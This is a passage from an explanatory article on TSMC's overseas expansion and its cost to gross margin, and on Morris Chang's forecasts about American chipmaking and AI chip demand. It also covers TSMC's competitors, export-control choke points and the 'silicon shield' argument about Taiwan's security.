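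TSMC reports the cost of expanding abroad as a reduction in the whole company's gross margin. In July 2026, it forecast that new overseas fabs would lower that margin by 2 to 3 percentage points early in the next several years and by 3 to 4 points later. According to Stock Alarm's copy of the October 2025 earnings call, TSMC lowered its estimate for 2025 to between 1 and 2 points, down from 2 to 3, citing its larger overall scale.

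These figures can't be converted into a cost gap for Arizona, because they also cover fabs in other countries and the expense of starting production. If Arizona provides about 3% of revenue at a margin 16 points below the average, as in the example with the $97 chip, it lowers the company's margin by only about half a point. Most of the 2 to 3 points would have to come from somewhere else.

Chen reported that investors worried more about profitability than about the size of the Arizona spending. So far, 2-nanometre production has reduced TSMC's margin at least as much as foreign factories have. The company expected the start of 2-nanometre production to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. The margin fell to 66.4% in the third quarter, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed the drop to 2-nanometre shipments.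 But a new node usually gets cheaper as production grows, while TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce the margin by more over time.

Customers may be paying part of the difference. In October 2026 Wei said TSMC's prices depend on where it makes the chips as well as on the technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026). Higher prices for Arizona chips would raise the plant's profit without lowering its running costs.

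Chang's forecast about cost has therefore held up better than his claim that US chipmaking was futile. In late 2025, TSMC still said that its overseas fabs cost more. It planned to bring costs down in Arizona as it expanded there, and expected to be the "most efficient and cost-effective manufacturer" in each region. That is an easier standard to meet than Chang's, because a fab can be the cheapest in America and still cost far more than one in Taiwan.

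### Would it last without government support?

It is hard to say how much of the expansion depends on Washington. Wei told investors in July that TSMC was adding the $100 billion because demand was strong, though he also mentioned support from federal, state and city governments. The Commerce Department called the same investment a result of the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. Both explanations could be right, though TSMC and the department each had a reason to favor their own.

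Demand clearly plays some part. TSMC has been converting older equipment to make more 3-nanometre chips and trying to get more output from every fab. Wei said in October that the company had sent a team to assess sites in Texas. It was also discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on condition that TSMC operate the plant.

But customers who can't get enough chips will accept expensive ones, so a high-cost plant is easier to run during a shortage. Chang's prediction was about competition, and the Arizona fab has faced little of it. Its most obvious rivals are TSMC's own fabs in Taiwan, and TSMC sets the prices at both. A slump would be a better test. If the Taiwanese fabs had idle machines, TSMC and its customers would save money by moving orders there, and only political pressure or a wish for security would keep those orders in Arizona.

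### Paying for insurance

Supporters of onshoring can accept that American chips cost more and still think they are worth buying. They can see the extra cost as a premium for insurance against losing the supply from Taiwan, and consider it worth paying even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Suppose, in another invented example, that an American chip costs $50 more and that each year there is a 2% chance that supplies from Taiwan will stop. The extra $50 is worth paying if being without the chip would cost the buyer more than $2,500. Lacking a $200 chip could cost that much because it can hold up a car or a server worth far more. The chip shortage during the pandemic had already pushed up the price of cars and appliances.

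Biden came close to this argument in Phoenix when he said that the companies there all depended on a strong supply chain, but he spent most of the speech on jobs and growth. Chang addressed it directly in the podcast, where he acknowledged that some people thought Taiwan might not be safe, but said that in a war "we all have a lot more than just chips to worry about".

A war would do terrible damage in other ways, but the United States would still need chips, perhaps more urgently than before. Chang's choice between war and no war also leaves out events such as a major earthquake, which could interrupt supplies in peacetime.

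Chang gave a better reply in March 2023, when he guessed that the United States already made more than enough chips for its essential security needs. That accepts that the country needs some domestic chipmaking for security and disputes only how much. But he was counting chips of all kinds. Biden had complained, in a clip that opened the podcast, that America could not make the most advanced chips, and a large supply of older ones would not replace them.

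The Arizona site doesn't yet provide full protection either. ITHome reported in August 2026 that AI chips made there for Nvidia still had to be flown to Taiwan for advanced packaging, because most of TSMC's packaging capacity is on the island. TSMC has begun building a packaging plant in Arizona, but over the next few years it plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere.

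## What has Chang said about AI demand and Taiwan's position?

TSMC is building all these plants because its customers want more AI chips than it can make. Chang first spoke publicly about their requests on 24 February 2024, in a speech at the opening of TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan. He said AI customers were talking about needing three, five or ten fabs, rather than tens of thousands of wafers. "Well, I can hardly believe that one," he added. He guessed that demand would lie "between tens of thousands of wafers and tens of fabs", according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Customers Request Construction of Additional AI Chip Fabs* (2024), which took the remarks from Nikkei Asia.

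Wang (2024), in *TSMC launches Kumamoto chip fab*, left out Chang's disbelief and wrote that he expected enormous demand for AI chips, "requiring tens of thousands wafers and 10 fabs". This presents a request he doubted as his own forecast, and adds together two quantities he had given as opposite ends of a range. TechPowerUp overstated his doubt by calling ten new plants "extremely fanciful". It also mentioned reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted trillions of dollars for chip factories, but Chang didn't name the customers who made the request.

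AI was a small part of the speech, which was mostly about Japan. Chang had gone there in 1968 to discuss a joint venture between Texas Instruments and Sony. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, told him the yield would pleasantly surprise him, and it did. Chang said he was waiting to see whether the yield would surprise him again, though that would be harder because TSMC already had good yields in Taiwan. He also hoped the fab would start a renaissance of Japanese chipmaking. *Japan lost its early lead in chips* (Lim, 2024), an article in Fortune, is entirely about that hope and doesn't mention the AI customers.

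Chang's later comments on AI were less specific. When he launched his memoir in December 2024, he said Intel should have focused on AI instead of on becoming a foundry, according to Reuters, but that was hindsight about one company. In a late-2026 speech, he told graduates that the world would change very fast and that they should never stop learning, according to 张's report, which includes no forecast of AI demand.

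### How much is ten fabs?

Fabs have no standard size. In its 2022 annual report, TSMC (2023) said that the two fabs it was then planning in Arizona would together make over 600,000 wafers a year, or about 300,000 each. At that rate, one fab could make 50,000 wafers in two months, and ten would make 3 million a year.

Chang gave no period for the 50,000 wafers at the low end of his range, but chipmakers usually count capacity by the month. At 50,000 wafers a month, the low end equals the capacity of two Arizona fabs, and ten fabs would be only five times as much. If he meant 50,000 a year, ten fabs would be 60 times as much, and almost any outcome would fall within the range.

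The upper end is also unclear. Chang said "tens of fabs", which could mean 20 or more. The Kumamoto fabs were also going to be bigger than the Arizona ones. *Morris Chang* (Lin, 2024) reported a plan for two fabs with a combined capacity of more than 100,000 wafers a month, so ten fabs of that size would make over 6 million a year. The remark shows that Chang doubted his customers' largest requests, but it is too vague to be of much use as a forecast.

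### What customers wanted by 2026

Those requests look more reasonable now that TSMC is building on the scale Chang found hard to believe. In October 2026 C. C. Wei said that TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction around the world, according to the transcript published by 张雅琦 of Wallstreetcn. Some of them will serve phones and other products, so this isn't a count of AI fabs.

TSMC has also changed its plans for its second fab in Kumamoto. In 2024 it intended to make 6- and 7-nanometre chips there, but it now plans to make 3-nanometre chips from 2028. TSMC doesn't usually add capacity to a node that has reached its target, but it is making an exception for the 3-nanometre node.

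A few months before the Kumamoto speech, TSMC (2023) forecast revenue of $18.8 billion to $19.6 billion for the last quarter of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $46.7 billion, up 41% from a year earlier, as 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. TSMC expects revenue for the whole year to grow about 44% in dollar terms. Some of the growth comes from higher prices, so the number of wafers has grown more slowly than revenue.

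High-performance computing brought in 68% of the third quarter's revenue, and smartphones 21%. The high-performance category includes other processors as well as AI accelerators, so AI's share is smaller than 68%.

TSMC started 2026 with a capital budget of $52 billion to $56 billion and later raised it to between $60 billion and $64 billion (TSMC, 2026). The raised budget is about ten times the 2010 budget that alarmed Chang's directors. TSMC's share of the pure-play foundry market rose from 65% in the second quarter of 2024 to 75% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026).

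Single customers now place orders as large as the whole market's once were. In June 2026 the broker KGI reported that AMD had doubled its planned 2027 demand for TSMC's advanced packaging, to 210,000 wafers. This is only a broker's estimate, and it doesn't convert neatly into fabs because packaging wafers aren't the same as the wafers that chips are made on, but it covers just one customer's demand for one year. Chang was probably too sceptical, though his range was wide enough to include what happened.

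### How long will the demand last?

At the annual meeting in June 2026, a shareholder asked Wei when TSMC's capital spending would level off and which market signals would lead the company to cut it. Wei wasn't sure when it would level off, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews, but he said forecasts from customers and from their own customers made him very confident about the next few years.

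Wei told reporters afterwards that growth that year was "insane", but that supply and demand would eventually balance, as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. He said AI had developed much faster than anyone expected, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能* (2026). In October he couldn't say whether the shortage would get better or worse, because customers kept asking for more while TSMC expanded. AI chips were still scarce in November, when another TSMC executive, Kevin Zhang, spoke at a forum covered in DIGITIMES's *張曉強：AI算力成最關鍵商品 台積電AI晶片供不應求* (2026).

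Orders placed during a shortage can exaggerate demand. Suppose a customer needs 100 wafers but expects to receive only half of what it orders. It will order 200, and once supply catches up, it will no longer want the extra 100. TSMC seems alert to the risk of building too much. Wei said it had sent teams to check how quickly American data centers were being built and whether they had enough power. Those checks can show that customers will be able to use the chips, but not that AI will earn enough to pay for the next order.

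Investors were worried about that. KGI wrote in June that investors no longer doubted that AI demand was real but did doubt that AI revenue could keep up with the spending. Focus Taiwan reported that technology stocks led Taiwan's share index to close down 3.41% on 15 October, the day TSMC announced a record profit. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. Such a fall is evidence that investors doubt the boom will last, though share prices also fall for other reasons and TSMC still had more orders than it could fill.

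### A company that every power wants

Chang predicted before the AI boom that governments would compete for TSMC. In 2024, according to Taiwan News, he recalled telling employees at the 2019 sports day that the company's success would make it a battleground for geopolitical strategists. He also said in 2024 that TSMC was "now truly a turf all major powers want to secure", in Bloomberg's translation. The Taipei Times reported a milder version in 2023, in which he recalled predicting that many countries would want TSMC's services and said this had come true.

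The milder version is easier to confirm. At Kumamoto, Chang said Japan's economy ministry had invited TSMC in 2019, the year of his prediction, to build a plant. Japan later offered about ¥1.2 trillion (about $8 billion) for the two Kumamoto fabs. Besides its Arizona fabs, TSMC also agreed to build one in Dresden, Germany, with three European companies. So far governments have competed for TSMC with subsidies and pressure, and have tried to control who receives its chips.

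Chang worried that the same governments would help create rivals. In October 2023 he named as possible competitors Kyushu, which has plenty of water and power, and Singapore, which he considered ideal for foundries. Four months later he opened TSMC's own fab in Kyushu. A good site for chipmaking may therefore compete with Taiwan but not with TSMC. Chang thought rivals would struggle to copy TSMC's system for sharing designs and tools with its partners. He also cited the loyalty of Taiwan's engineers, only 4% to 5% of whom left each year.

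TSMC's strongest competitors are still Intel and Samsung, both older companies. Both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first was due, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Yet Samsung's share of the foundry market slipped to 6.4% in the third quarter, and Counterpoint Research said the company still needed better yields to win advanced orders.

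### The choke points

Chang also represented Taiwan at the leaders' meetings of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, in 2006 and every year from 2018 to 2023. Taiwan belongs to APEC under the name "Chinese Taipei" and sends an envoy to these meetings because China objects to its president attending. Chang was therefore a regular representative of Taiwan when he made many of his remarks about trade and China.

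In August 2023, Chang bluntly told The New York Times that the United States and its partners controlled the industry's choke points, and that China could do little if they chose to use them. A choke point is a step that chipmakers can't avoid and very few suppliers can perform. The clearest example is the lithography done with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines.

China's chip industry has nevertheless kept growing. SMIC, its largest foundry, had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint Research ranked it third, with 5% of the market. Its share was also about 5% a year earlier, and the market had grown by 36% since then, so SMIC must have grown quickly. Counterpoint attributes the record to strong local demand and to orders moving over from abroad. The American controls may even have helped SMIC by sending it Chinese customers.

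This doesn't refute Chang, because a foundry can grow by selling older chips. Most of the market's growth came from advanced nodes and packaging, and TSMC took a larger share of it than SMIC. TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue from 7-nanometre and newer chips. Testing whether the choke points still hold would require knowing how many advanced chips SMIC can make and at what yield, which its total revenue doesn't show.

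The second half of Chang's claim was too strong even in 2023, because China's new controls on chipmaking metals showed that it had choke points of its own.

### Does making chips protect Taiwan?

Many people hope that Taiwan's importance to the chip industry will deter China from attacking it. The journalist Craig Addison popularized this idea as the "silicon shield" in the early 2000s. The shield could work because China itself buys Taiwanese chips and would lose them in a war. The United States and other countries also need the chips, which gives them a reason to help defend the island.

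Chang gave the idea limited support on the CBS program *60 Minutes* in October 2022. He said that because TSMC supplied so many of the world's chips, someone whose priority was economic well-being might refrain from attacking. He added that TSMC would be destroyed in a war. His claim depends on the attacker's priorities, and it fits his assumption, when he discussed American fabs, that there would be no war. His remark about a turf that all major powers want is a different idea, because people fight over valuable territory as well as protect it.

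Critics of the silicon shield doubt that Chang's condition holds. China's leaders regard Taiwan as part of their country and might accept a severe economic loss to take it. *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, so that China couldn't capture them. But that threat, too, would deter China only if its leaders cared enough about the chips.

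Export controls may weaken the first part of the shield. If China can't buy TSMC's best AI chips, it has less to lose when production stops, and its rivals have more to lose. Some protection remains, since China still needs many other chips.

Overseas fabs could weaken the second part, because countries that can make their own advanced chips have less reason to defend Taiwan for its factories. That would take a long time at the current pace. TSMC is planning more than twice as many new advanced plants in Taiwan as abroad, and its foreign fabs would still depend on engineers and research in Taiwan.
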